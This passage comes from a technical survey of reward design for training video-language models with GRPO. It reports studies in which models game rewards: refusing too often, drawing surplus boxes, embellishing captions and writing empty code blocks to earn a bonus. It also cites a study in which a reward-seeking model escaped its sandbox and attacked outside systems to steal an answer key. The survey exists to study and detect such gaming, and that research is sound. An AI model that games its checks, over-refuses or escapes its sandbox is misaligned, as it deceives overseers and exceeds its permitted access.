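| All stages trained together from the start | 61.2 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| Advantages not separated by stage | 62.1 | 57.4 | 61.4 |
| No reward for declining to answer | 59.2 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| No penalty for overturning a correct answer | 61.8 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Full method | 59.7 | 56.6 | 62.5 |

On LongVideoBench, separating the advantages raised the final score by 1.1 points. It also turned a loss of 0.7 points between the initial and final answers into a gain of 2.8, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence of real self-correction.

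However, part of that gain comes from a worse starting point. The full method's initial answers were 2.4 points less accurate than those of the version without separation. Its final score is only 0.4 points above that version's initial score, which requires no verification or final search. The stages correct errors, but on this benchmark most of those errors are ones the other version didn't make. A designer should therefore compare the final score with the best single-stage score as well as with the same model's first attempt.

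### Normalising each reward before adding them

Separate advantages need a response with clearly marked parts. When several rewards apply to the whole response, the trainer can still normalise each one separately and then add the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this for text models. If $A^{(n)}_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ computed from reward $n$ alone, the combined advantage is

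$$A_i = w_1 A^{(1)}_i + w_2 A^{(2)}_i + \dots$$

The trainer then normalises these values over the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Separate normalisation is motivated by the fact that GRPO treats different outcomes alike. For example, consider a group of two rollouts scored on two requirements worth 1 point each. Total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 2, so satisfying both requirements counts no more than satisfying one. With each reward normalised separately, the advantages in the second case are twice as large.

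A more important benefit for gated rewards is that the weights again affect the size of the advantages in tied groups. In the all-wrong group with a format reward, GRPO gives advantages of ±1 whatever the format weight. With this method, a format weight of 0.1 gives ±0.1 before the batch step, which scales all groups by the same factor. The same applies to a step reward in an all-correct group.

In the four-rollout example with a step weight of 0.5, the advantages before the batch step are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The step scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 and the answer rewards 0.5, so normalising both to 1 increases the influence of the step scores. The weight at which the well-reasoned wrong answer overtakes the poorly reasoned correct one therefore falls from 1.43 to 1, and a weight chosen for a plain sum won't have the same effect here.

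The increase is much larger when the step scores barely differ. If they were 0.71 and 0.70 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the difference would barely affect a plain sum, but separate normalisation would still turn it into ±1 before weighting. Separate normalisation therefore suits clear pass-or-fail rewards better than a noisy judge's fractional scores. Rounding the judge's scores to a few levels first would reduce the problem.

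Liu and colleagues tested the method on calling software tools, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Average accuracy was 32.8% with their method and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% and 76.3% of responses, respectively, had the correct format. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, no response had the correct format, probably because the format reward's range is only a sixth of the correctness reward's and nothing compensated for the difference.

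### Lower weights or a gate

Liu and colleagues also used the mathematics experiment to compare the two obvious ways to make one reward less important than another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. A smaller model trained the same way reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell.

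Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed very little. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the share of responses over the limit moved by less than 1.5 percentage points with either method. The model clearly started to write longer answers again only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, at full weight. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks and come from the published scores.

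| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Average accuracy | Average over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 | 4.9 |

The gate relaxed the length limit far more than halving the weight did. With GRPO, the gate improved AIME scores but left average accuracy unchanged, and with GDPO it added 1.4 points. With the gate in place, changing the weight also had a more predictable effect. If a format or length reward dominates video training, designers should therefore try a gate before searching for a better weight.

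None of these experiments used video or scores from a judge. Separate normalisation controls how much each reward counts, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The film-trailer model used separately normalised rewards, and it still did better when the weight on its process reward fell to zero partway through training.

The table compares the main choices.

| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
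|---|---|---|
| Add the step reward to the answer reward | Losing partial credit and getting no signal from all-wrong groups | Training can reinforce wrong answers, even at low weights on hard questions |
| Pay the step reward only for correct answers | Earning reward from steps that end in a wrong answer | All-wrong groups are silent, and the step score alone decides all-correct groups |
| Require a perception check first | Rewarding lucky answers from a model that misread the input | Every question needs a checklist, and the model gets less reasoning practice where it sees poorly |
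| Use step scores only in all-wrong groups | Silence on hard questions, and step scores that override correct answers | Poor reasoning behind a correct answer gets no penalty of its own |
| Give each part or stage its own advantage | Penalising good observations for a later mistake | The response needs fixed parts, and each part needs a sound reward |
| Normalise each reward before adding | Weights that stop working in tied groups | Small, noisy differences in a judge's scores become large |
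| Reduce the step weight during training | A step reward that helps early and harms later | The designer has to find the right time to reduce it |

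## Evidence that models game format, keyword and relevance rewards

Format checks, keyword matches and relevance scores measure only surface signs of good work, so a model may be able to earn these rewards without doing the task. The evidence that models game format and keyword rewards is solid, though most of it comes from models that read still images. There is very little direct evidence that video models game relevance scores.

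### A controlled study on images

The broadest controlled test is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions with different rewards, then used the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B to evaluate the responses. They also ran a smaller set of experiments on chart questions. None of the experiments used video.

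Most of the questions test safety. Each combines an image with a request, and the model should answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,439 example responses, trained it with GRPO on 649 benign and risky questions, and tested it on another 320. In a second version, they added borderline questions, which they call "ambiguous", to the training and test sets.

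The "outcome-only" reward checks the response for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and sets the score from the question's risk label. It never compares the response with a correct answer, so it is not an answer reward in the sense used here, and "structure-only reward" is a better name.

| Question | Response contains a refusal | Response contains no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
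| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Every response also loses 0.01 points per word and gains 0.1 if it is longer than five words. Very repetitive responses lose 0.3.

The "answer-aware" reward doesn't fully check the answer either. It makes the refusal scores smaller, no longer favours refusing ambiguous questions, and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference response:

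$$k = 3\sqrt{c}$$

where $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's response. A response with a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points, even if it combines them into a false statement.

### How the study measures hacking

The evaluator sees the image, the question, its risk label and the reference response. It labels a response as hacking if, for example, the response is generic, refuses without good reason or is much less helpful than the reference. In a separate comparison, it scores the responses from before and after GRPO from 0 to 10. Yao and colleagues derive four measures from these judgments:

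- The reward hacking rate is the share of the GRPO-trained model's responses that the evaluator labels as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only over questions where GRPO raised the training reward.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the evaluator's score. Despite its name, the calculation doesn't include the training reward, and a negative value means that the responses got worse.
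- The worse rate is the share of questions on which the evaluator's score fell.

Suppose a test has five questions:

| Question | Training reward, before → after | Hacking after GRPO | Evaluator's score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 → 1.2 | Yes | 7 → 3 |
| B | 0.6 → 1.3 | Yes | 6 → 4 |
| C | 0.5 → 1.0 | No | 5 → 7 |
| D | 1.1 → 0.9 | No | 6 → 7 |
| E | 1.2 → 1.0 | No | 8 → 7 |

Two of the five responses count as hacking, so the hacking rate is 40%. The training reward rose on A, B and C, and two of those three count as hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 67%. The score changes are −4, −2, +2, +1 and −1. Their mean is −0.8, which is the reward-oracle gap, and three of the five are negative, so the worse rate is 60%.

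Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is creating new failures when the newly rewarded failure rate is above the hacking rate, as it was in several of their runs. The measure doesn't quite prove this, because the model may have already refused a question before GRPO and then learned a shorter refusal with a higher reward. That would count as a newly rewarded failure even though the model was already failing on the question. Counting the responses that changed from acceptable to hacking would show whether GRPO created new failures. The reward-oracle gap is better evidence of harm because it compares each response with the earlier one.

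### What the structure-only reward taught

With the structure-only reward, the 2B model's training reward rose while the quality of its responses fell. It ended with a hacking rate of 42.6% and a reward-oracle gap of −0.98. This counts as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition, because the model became worse than it was before optimisation.

Yao and colleagues say the model refuses too much because the scores for refusing and answering differ by 6 points on a risky question but only 3 on a benign one. However, GRPO's normalisation should remove most of this imbalance. If half the group refuses, the advantages are about +1 and −1 in both cases, and on a benign question the refusals get the −1. Refusals could still spread from risky questions to benign ones that look similar, but the reward doesn't directly encourage this.

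The length penalty may matter more. On a benign question, any response without a refusal phrase earns 1.5 points, regardless of content. If all eight rollouts answer, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length. If four answers have 20 words and four have 120, the short ones score one point more, and GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. The model would then learn to give short, generic answers, which the evaluator also counts as hacking. This is an inference from the formula, and tracking the length of benign answers during training would test it.

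For ambiguous questions, the structure-only reward directly favours refusal, although the reference response answers the question and adds a short safety note. With this reward, adding ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. With the answer-aware reward, which slightly favours answering them, the rate still rose from 25.5% to 30.6%. Ambiguous questions therefore seem harder to reward well in general, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the test set changed.

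### What checking the answer changed

The table gives hacking rates, as percentages, on the test set without ambiguous questions.

| Model | Structure-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware, plus keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate at every model size. The drop of about 17 points for the two smaller models is far too large to be chance on 320 questions, but the 4.6-point drop at 8B could be. The reward-oracle gap was also positive at every size (+0.01 to +0.48), so the average response improved.

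This result suggests that even a crude comparison with a reference can help, but the word overlap may not account for all of the improvement, because the answer-aware reward also changed the scores for refusing. The improvement also probably looks somewhat larger than it is, because the evaluator is given the same kind of reference response that the reward trains the model to imitate.

Many responses can also get worse when the average score improves. With the answer-aware reward, the average score at 8B was almost unchanged, but 41.7% of responses got worse, and even at 32B, 26.4% got worse.

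### Keyword checks for visual evidence

The third reward adds a check on visual evidence. Before training, a model listed the objects, people and actions in each image, about 19 items on average. The reward rises when a response mentions items on the list and falls when it uses content words found in neither the list nor the reference response.

A model can exploit this by naming objects. Suppose a response has 20 different content words, ten of which appear in the reference and none on the image's list of 19 items. If the model adds ten words from the list, it gains 0.54 points for evidence, and the penalty for unsupported words shrinks by 0.27. The extra length lowers the score by 0.10, so the net gain is 0.71. The added words don't have to form a true statement about the image. "The knife is next to the phone" scores the same as "the phone is next to the knife" or a bare list.

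The keyword check raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Yao and colleagues attribute this to superficial mentions of objects. At 2B, the rise from 25.5% to 27.7% is about seven responses, which could easily be chance. A rise at every size makes a real effect more likely, but the four results aren't independent because all the models answered the same test questions. The safest conclusion is that the check didn't help.

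On the chart questions, the researchers instead used a judge that checks the response's claims against the image and rates them as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence rewards help only when the verifier is reliable.

That conclusion is plausible, but this contrast doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the task changed too. Charts contain exact values that a judge can read off, while the safety questions involve deciding whether to answer at all. The training judge was also the same model as the evaluator, Qwen3-VL-235B, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model accepts. A cleaner experiment would use both verifiers on both tasks and a different model, or people, for the evaluation.

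Even so, leaving out a keyword check is sensible advice for video. A list of objects doesn't record the order of events, so a response that describes a video backwards could match it perfectly.

### Training on format alone

The chart experiments also included a reward for format alone. Training raised this reward by a factor of 4.7, but accuracy rose only by a factor of 1.1. For each unit of reward gained, accuracy rose by 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that depended on the answer.

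As expected, a model trained only on format mostly learns format. More worryingly, the evaluator's scores fell during this training even though accuracy rose slightly. In one published example, the model answers correctly but supports its answer with visual evidence it made up, a fault that accuracy alone doesn't measure.

A format reward can also change behaviour when combined with other rewards, which is how designers usually use it. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to request frames from a video over several turns. With a format reward, the number of frame requests dropped rapidly early in training, and the final recipe left the reward out. A likely reason for the drop is that every extra turn is another chance to make a format error, so answering immediately is the safest way to earn the reward. Designers who see high format scores in a multi-turn system should check that the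 model is still using its tools.

### Model size and algorithm

With the structure-only reward, the hacking rate fell as model size increased, from 42.6% at 2B to 18.3% at 32B. But 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than before GRPO. The hacking rate therefore understates the damage, since many responses evidently lost quality in ways that the evaluator didn't classify as hacking.

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a deliberately bad reward. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses that contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for nearly everything else. They trained models with 2B to 8B parameters using GRPO, DAPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and usually doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

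| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

They recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable, because its normalisation weakens extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this for large rewards. If one of eight rollouts finds the sentence and the others score −1, that rollout's advantage is +2.65 with GRPO and +6 with RLOO. But GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward at 2B, so it may only delay the hacking. Comparing the algorithms at the same level of reward would show whether GRPO reduces hacking or only delays it. The normalisation strengthens small rewards, such as a format bonus of 0.1 in a group where every answer is wrong.

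None of these rates is an upper limit. In a small controlled test, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO with a flawed checker and sampled only 320 responses per run. The share of test responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five runs. More than half of the accepted responses were already wrong before GRPO began, so training had many wrong responses to reinforce.

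The main weakness of the image study is that Yao and colleagues used a model instead of human raters, and this model belongs to the same family as the models they trained. They acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. The large differences between rewards are probably real, but human raters need to check the smaller ones.

### Surplus boxes in object detection

Three model-development projects ran into similar problems. The clearest numbers come from *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find objects in images. The prompt names several kinds of object, some of them absent from the image, and the model draws a box around each object it finds.

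The reward was mean average precision, a standard detection score that accounts for both missed objects and false boxes. The standard scoring program skips any category that doesn't appear in the correct answer for that image, so a box for an absent object doesn't lower the reward. The model learned to list every category in the prompt and also repeated boxes. Its responses became much longer during training, especially without a KL penalty.

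The fix was to multiply the reward by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of true objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

If an image contains three of the objects and the model draws 12 boxes, it keeps a quarter of its reward. The table shows results on a filtered version of COCO, a standard detection dataset, and on OVDEval, a harder benchmark.

| Training | COCO, mean average precision | COCO, precision | COCO, recall | OVDEval |
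|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| GRPO, mean average precision as reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| GRPO, with the penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training with the first reward made the model worse than it was without training, but adding the penalty made it much better than the untrained model. The reward and the test metric had the same name, but the test metric was computed over the whole dataset, where every category appears somewhere and false boxes lower the score.

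The same correction would help with video segments. It would lower the reward from 0.8 to 0.13 in the earlier example, where a model listed all six ten-second stretches of a one-minute video.

### Embellished captions

In *VideoCap-R1*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO to list the people and objects in a video, with their attributes and actions, and then write a caption. One reward compared the list with an annotated one. For the other, a text-only judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave the caption up to ten points for covering the listed elements and up to ten for natural-sounding language.

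The model learned to add psychological details that the judge scored highly but that had little to do with what the video showed. Such details make a caption read more naturally, and a judge that never sees the video can't check whether a woman on a forest path is lost in thought.

Meng and colleagues replaced this score with event coverage. The judge checks which events from a reference description appear in the caption, and the reward is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the share that appear. The table gives results for both versions on four caption measures.

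| Caption reward | DREAM-1K, events | VDC, detail | CAREBENCH, actions | CAREBENCH, objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29.8 | 39.6 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 32.0 |
| Judge's direct score | 32.5 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| Event coverage | 34.2 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

The averages differ by only 0.2 points, and the version trained with the score that the model gamed did better on two of the four measures. Both versions also beat the untrained model by a wide margin. The evidence of hacking therefore comes from Meng and colleagues' reading of the captions, not from a fall in test scores. They don't report how often the embellishments occurred.

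Rewarding event coverage also solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't penalise additions. On DREAM-1K, the final model's recall of true events rose from 26.8 before training to 34.7, but its precision stayed at 33.6. One of its published captions still ends by calling the scenery "serene and peaceful". Scoring precision as well as coverage would discourage invented events, and a judge with access to the frames could check other added details.

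A judge that sees the video can still be gamed. *Wan-R1* (2026) trains a model to generate videos of an agent solving a maze, and used Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether each video reached the solution. The model learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but wrong paths. Rewards computed from the correct path gave more stable training. This model generates videos rather than answering questions about them, but a designer might use the same kind of judge for video reasoning.

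### Empty code for a tool bonus

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to write Python code that crops or measures images. In a pilot run without a cold start, Qwen2.5-VL wrote some code early on, much of it broken, then stopped and answered directly. After the researchers added a bonus for writing code, the model began to produce code that ran, but it later wrote exactly one block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

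The bonus rewarded any response that contained a code block, so adding an empty block was the easiest way to earn it. Giving the bonus only for correct answers wouldn't fully solve this, since the model could still add an empty block whenever it could answer without tools. Requiring the code to run would exclude some empty blocks, but a single line that prints a word would still qualify.

Hong and colleagues instead taught tool use in a cold start, using only examples with working code and correct answers. They then ran reinforcement learning with accuracy and format rewards and no tool bonus. The model used tools less often after this, but still made many calls on harder questions. Because they added the cold start and removed the bonus together, we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more. The cold start was probably necessary, since the model had also abandoned code in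 the run without a bonus.

Video systems that reward frame requests face the same risk. *FrameThinker* describes a model that collapsed into repetitive, low-effort requests when the bonus for frame actions was unconditional, much like Xie and colleagues' model without its gate. *Select Less, Reason More* (2025) gives a small fixed reward for every frame selection. It also scores the chosen frames against annotated ones, which should discourage careless selections, but the fixed reward could still encourage unnecessary ones.

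### Relevance scores in video

A relevance score rates how well the frames or time ranges that a model cites match the evidence for the answer. Almost no direct evidence shows how video-language models game this score. No published experiment appears to have trained a video-language model on a relevance score and then used an independent check to measure how much of the rise in score was genuine.

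Recent papers mostly treat reward gaming as a design risk. *VideoTemp-o3* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for temporal IoU may choose segments arbitrarily, and subtracts a fixed penalty when the overlap is below a threshold. This widens the reward gap between poor and good guesses. But if every rollout in a group falls below the threshold, they all lose the same amount, and GRPO cancels the penalty.

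*TimeThink* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards each cited time range separately. It divides the reasoning into steps that each refer to a time range, and scores each step by its best IoU with any annotated evidence segment. A larger model chose these segments by rating clips for relevance. The trainer normalises the scores over all the steps in a group, multiplies them by 0.5 and adds each result to the ordinary advantage for the tokens in its step.

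Very long ranges lower the IoU, but a step can cite the right ten seconds, misdescribe everything in them and still score well. The reward can also favour repetition. Suppose the evidence runs from 40 to 50 seconds. One rollout cites exactly that range in three steps. Another cites it once, then looks at 10 to 20 seconds to rule out an alternative. The five scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. After normalisation and weighting, each matching step gets +0.25 and the step that ruled out the alternative gets −1.0. If both answers are correct, training discourages a useful check and reinforces citing the same range three times.

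This weakness is inferred from the formula and has not been observed. The training schedule may limit it, as it did for the film-trailer model's turn-level judge, because the second stage relaxes the relevance reward and relies mainly on outcome rewards. That stage took three of the four days of training.

The closest measurement is for a general score of reasoning quality. In *SarcasmMiner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to detect sarcasm in short clips with sound. A small text-only judge estimated whether the model's reasoning was valid. Adding the judge's score to the GRPO reward raised the share of reasoning the judge accepted from 84.5% to 90.4%, while accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 70.2%.

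The reasoning may have improved without changing many answers, or the model may have learned to write what the judge scores highly. These figures can't distinguish the two, because the same judge supplied both the reward and the measure. The judge also had no access to the clips' audio, so it couldn't confirm that a speaker's tone was "exaggerated". Having people listen to a sample of the clips and check the cited cues would be a much better test.

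The term "temporal hacking" can also be misleading here, because *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) uses it for models that rely on only a few frames of a video. That is a real problem for video training, but it doesn't show whether a model can inflate a relevance score. A relevant citation also doesn't prove that the model needed it for the answer, which requires a separate test.

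### Whether learned gaming spreads

Gaming a reward might also affect behaviour outside the task. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large language model in 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the starting model never did. It behaved well in tests that lacked a clear grader or a harmful way to earn a high reward. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports reward hacking without such severe effects, so whether they occur may depend on the training setup. No study appears to have tested this in video-language models.

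## Testing whether the model learned the task or the reward

When the reward rises during training, the model may be getting better at the task or only at scoring well. Training logs can give an early warning with almost no extra work. More direct tests, which remove or alter the video, come after training and need extra passes over a test set.

### What to log during training

The total reward can rise even when one of its parts falls. Suppose the answer reward has a weight of 1 and the step-level reward a weight of 0.5. If the average answer reward falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while the average step-level reward rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the total rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A team should therefore log each part separately, before weighting.

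The training run should also log response length, the number of turns and tool calls, the share of rollouts that hit a limit before finishing, and the share of responses that the scoring program can't read. Accuracy on held-out questions is the most important check. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a single dip of 2 points could easily be chance. A steady fall over several checks is a good reason to stop training.

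| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The step-level reward rises while held-out accuracy stays flat or falls | The model is learning the step score instead of the task |
| More rollouts hit a limit, as in the film-trailer experiment | Continuing to work earns more than finishing |
| The number of boxes, segments or steps grows with the reward | Extra items raise the score or cost nothing |
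| Responses shrink to a few words while the judge's scores jump | The model has found a phrase that the judge accepts |
| The format reward nears its maximum while tool calls disappear | The model avoids turns in which it could make a format error |

None of these patterns proves that the model is gaming the reward. Longer responses may contain better reasoning, and steps may improve before answers do. The next step is to read a few dozen rollouts that have a high step-level reward and a wrong answer. The newly rewarded failure rate from Yao and colleagues is a more systematic version of this check, since it counts failures only on questions where training raised the reward.

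### Removing the video

The simplest test after training is to ask the model the same questions without the video. The result is hard to interpret if the questions never required the video, so it makes sense to check the test set first.

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on three popular benchmarks, giving them only the questions and answer options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.2% on VideoMME, 61.1% on VideoMMMU and 63.4% on MMVU, where random guessing would score 25.0%, 9.8% and 19.8% respectively. Some of its correct answers must be lucky guesses. If the model guesses at random among four options whenever the text doesn't settle the question, its VideoMME score means that the text settles about 44% of that benchmark's questions.

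The problem can be much worse on specialised benchmarks. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), the four models with the highest text-only scores got 82% to 85%, and adding frames changed their scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. A small drop on that benchmark when frames are removed wouldn't mean that training had taught a model to ignore video.

One remedy is to test only on questions that a strong model can't answer from the text alone. The same filter can also improve training. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the training data of *Video-R1* and kept 69.1% of the questions. Training on those improved results by up to 6.2 points over training on the full set.

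The test should compare the model before and after training, both with and without the video. Suppose a model scores 55 with the video and 45 without it before training, then 60 with the video and 52 without it afterwards. Its accuracy with the video has risen by 5 points, but the benefit of seeing the video has shrunk from 10 points to 8. Training has probably taught it more about the questions than about the videos.

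Formatting can produce the same pattern. In Sadhu and Cooper's experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15.0% on their MVBench subset without frames before training and between 39.5% and 43.1% afterwards. The model may have learned only to name an option every time, as in their CLEVRER test. A team should count the unreadable answers in both conditions, or force the model to choose an option.

Researchers can test whether a model learned to use visual input by removing that input during training. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) does this with still images. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a target in a crowded scene from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers replaced the training images with gray canvases for the same 30 steps, almost none of the gain appeared in any of four seeds, even though they tested the model on real images. This is good evidence that the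 original gain came from learning to use the images. For video, researchers could train on black frames. Any benchmark gain from that run would have to come from something other than learning to use the video.

### Shuffling the frames

Shuffling the frames keeps their content but removes their order, so it is informative only for questions that depend on order. A small test set can also easily miss a real effect, as Sadhu and Cooper's intervals showed.

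*Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, tests models by shuffling the frames and, as a stronger intervention, by removing those that show the critical event. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of three models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points. Removing the event lowered it by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points, though on a smaller subset of the questions. On questions about whether an event is visible at all, removing the event lowered accuracy but shuffling did not. A model can answer such questions without tracking time, so it isn't a fault if shuffling leaves its accuracy on them unchanged.

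### Masking the evidence the model cites

In their November 2026 study, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy test whether an answer depends on the evidence the model cites by removing that evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B to write their reasoning as a chain of steps, each with a sub-question, a short answer, a time span and a box. The test takes three runs:

1. The model answers from the original frames, and a program records the boxes it cites.
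2. The program blacks out those boxes, and the model writes a new chain and answer.
3. The program instead blacks out boxes of the same sizes at random positions on the same frames, and the model answers again.

Only questions that the model answered correctly in the first run count. If $f_{\text{cited}}$ and $f_{\text{random}}$ are the shares of those answers that become wrong in the other two runs, then

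$$\text{cite gap} = f_{\text{cited}} - f_{\text{random}}$$

Suppose the model answers 800 questions correctly before any masking. Masking the boxes it cites makes 80 of those answers wrong (10%), and masking random boxes of the same size makes 36 wrong (4.5%), so the cite gap is 5.5 points. Without the size-matched control, all 80 changes would look like evidence that the citations matter, even though masking an equal area elsewhere makes 36 answers wrong.

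The test used CLEVRER and NExT-QA, which has questions about causes, timing and description in real videos. The models answered yes or no for each option, which made 2,537 items from 1,000 CLEVRER questions and 4,995 items from 999 NExT-QA questions. Each cited-box row in the table pools five models. The other rows come from related tests that remove whole objects.

| Dataset and mask | Correct answers flipped | Flipped by the control | Gap, in points |
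|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA, named entities on every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 |
| CLEVRER, annotated decisive objects on every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% | 49.5 |

Masking the cited boxes flipped about twice as many answers as masking random ones on CLEVRER, but it made almost no difference on NExT-QA. One model trained on both datasets had a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA, so a small model can cite evidence that its answers depend on.

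An ordinary grounding check would not have revealed the contrast. On CLEVRER, the four models trained on CLEVRER chains produced boxes that overlapped the named object with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 76% to 78% of cases. On NExT-QA, 60% to 62% of boxes overlapped what an object detector found, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes of the same size. The NExT-QA check is weaker because a detector of the same family had produced the training boxes. When one of the researchers judged 301 steps by eye, the box was on the named entity in only 52% of them.

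They also tested two other explanations for the small NExT-QA gap. The first was that the models ignored the video, but 29% of their correct answers flipped when every frame was black. Even among those answers, masking the cited boxes flipped 4.5% and masking random boxes flipped 3.9%. The second was that the random boxes overlapped the cited area, covering almost 40% of it on average, which could have hidden a difference. On items with no overlap, the gap was still between 0 and 0.6 points.

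### Removing the entity from the whole video

A better explanation is that the model can find the same evidence in other frames. If it cites a dog in two frames and the dog is visible in fourteen, blacking out the two cited boxes leaves the dog visible in the other twelve.

The entity-track test therefore removes every entity the reasoning chain names. A detector searches all 16 frames for each entity, and a program blacks out every detection along with the cited boxes. The control blacks out boxes of the same sizes away from the entity. For the two models tested, removing the entities flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. On items where the option was correct, it flipped 18.0%, compared with 7.6%. The answers depended on the named entity but not on the particular box cited for it.

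This is unsurprising given how Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained the models. For NExT-QA, a larger model wrote the example chains after seeing the correct answer, and each step only named an entity and a frame where it appeared. The training set then paired the same steps with the correct option and the answer "yes", and with a wrong option and the answer "no". In a hand check of 100 chains, 92 only located and described things. Nothing in these examples required the answer to follow from the box. CLEVRER's chains came from programs that compute the answer step by step, but its scenes also contain less repeated evidence, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the supervision from that of the videos.

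Even a large cite gap doesn't show that the model used the written chain to compute its answer. Models that wrote no chains also lost more answers when the annotated CLEVRER evidence was removed than when random regions were. Their gaps ranged from 6.3 to 11.9 points, compared with 6.2 to 9.4 for models that wrote chains. The chain may only describe evidence that the model would have used anyway. Testing whether the answer depends on the chain would require changing the chain's text while keeping the video the same, and the study doesn't include that test.

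Random boxes can also be a weak control when a scene is mostly empty, because they may land on bare floor. On CLEVRER, one model trained only on NExT-QA chains had a cite gap of 3.0 points. When the random boxes landed on other objects, the gap fell to 0.7, with an interval that included zero. The regions the model cited therefore mattered more than empty floor, but not measurably more than other objects. Its boxes also rarely matched the objects it named, so the cite gap should always appear next to a grounding check.

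For models that request frames or crops, a similar test replaces the returned image. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) gives image models a random patch instead of the crop they requested. A model trained with a reward given only for useful requests scored 11.0 points higher with the real crop than with a random patch. The difference was only 1.6 points for a supervised model and 1.7 points for one trained with an answer reward. A team working on video could return random frames and see whether accuracy falls.

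### Step-level rewards with no measurable effect

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tried to improve the CLEVRER chains with step-level rewards, and their Appendix N reports a null result. The composite reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + w\,(R_{\text{ground}} + R_{\text{need}} + R_{\text{order}})$$

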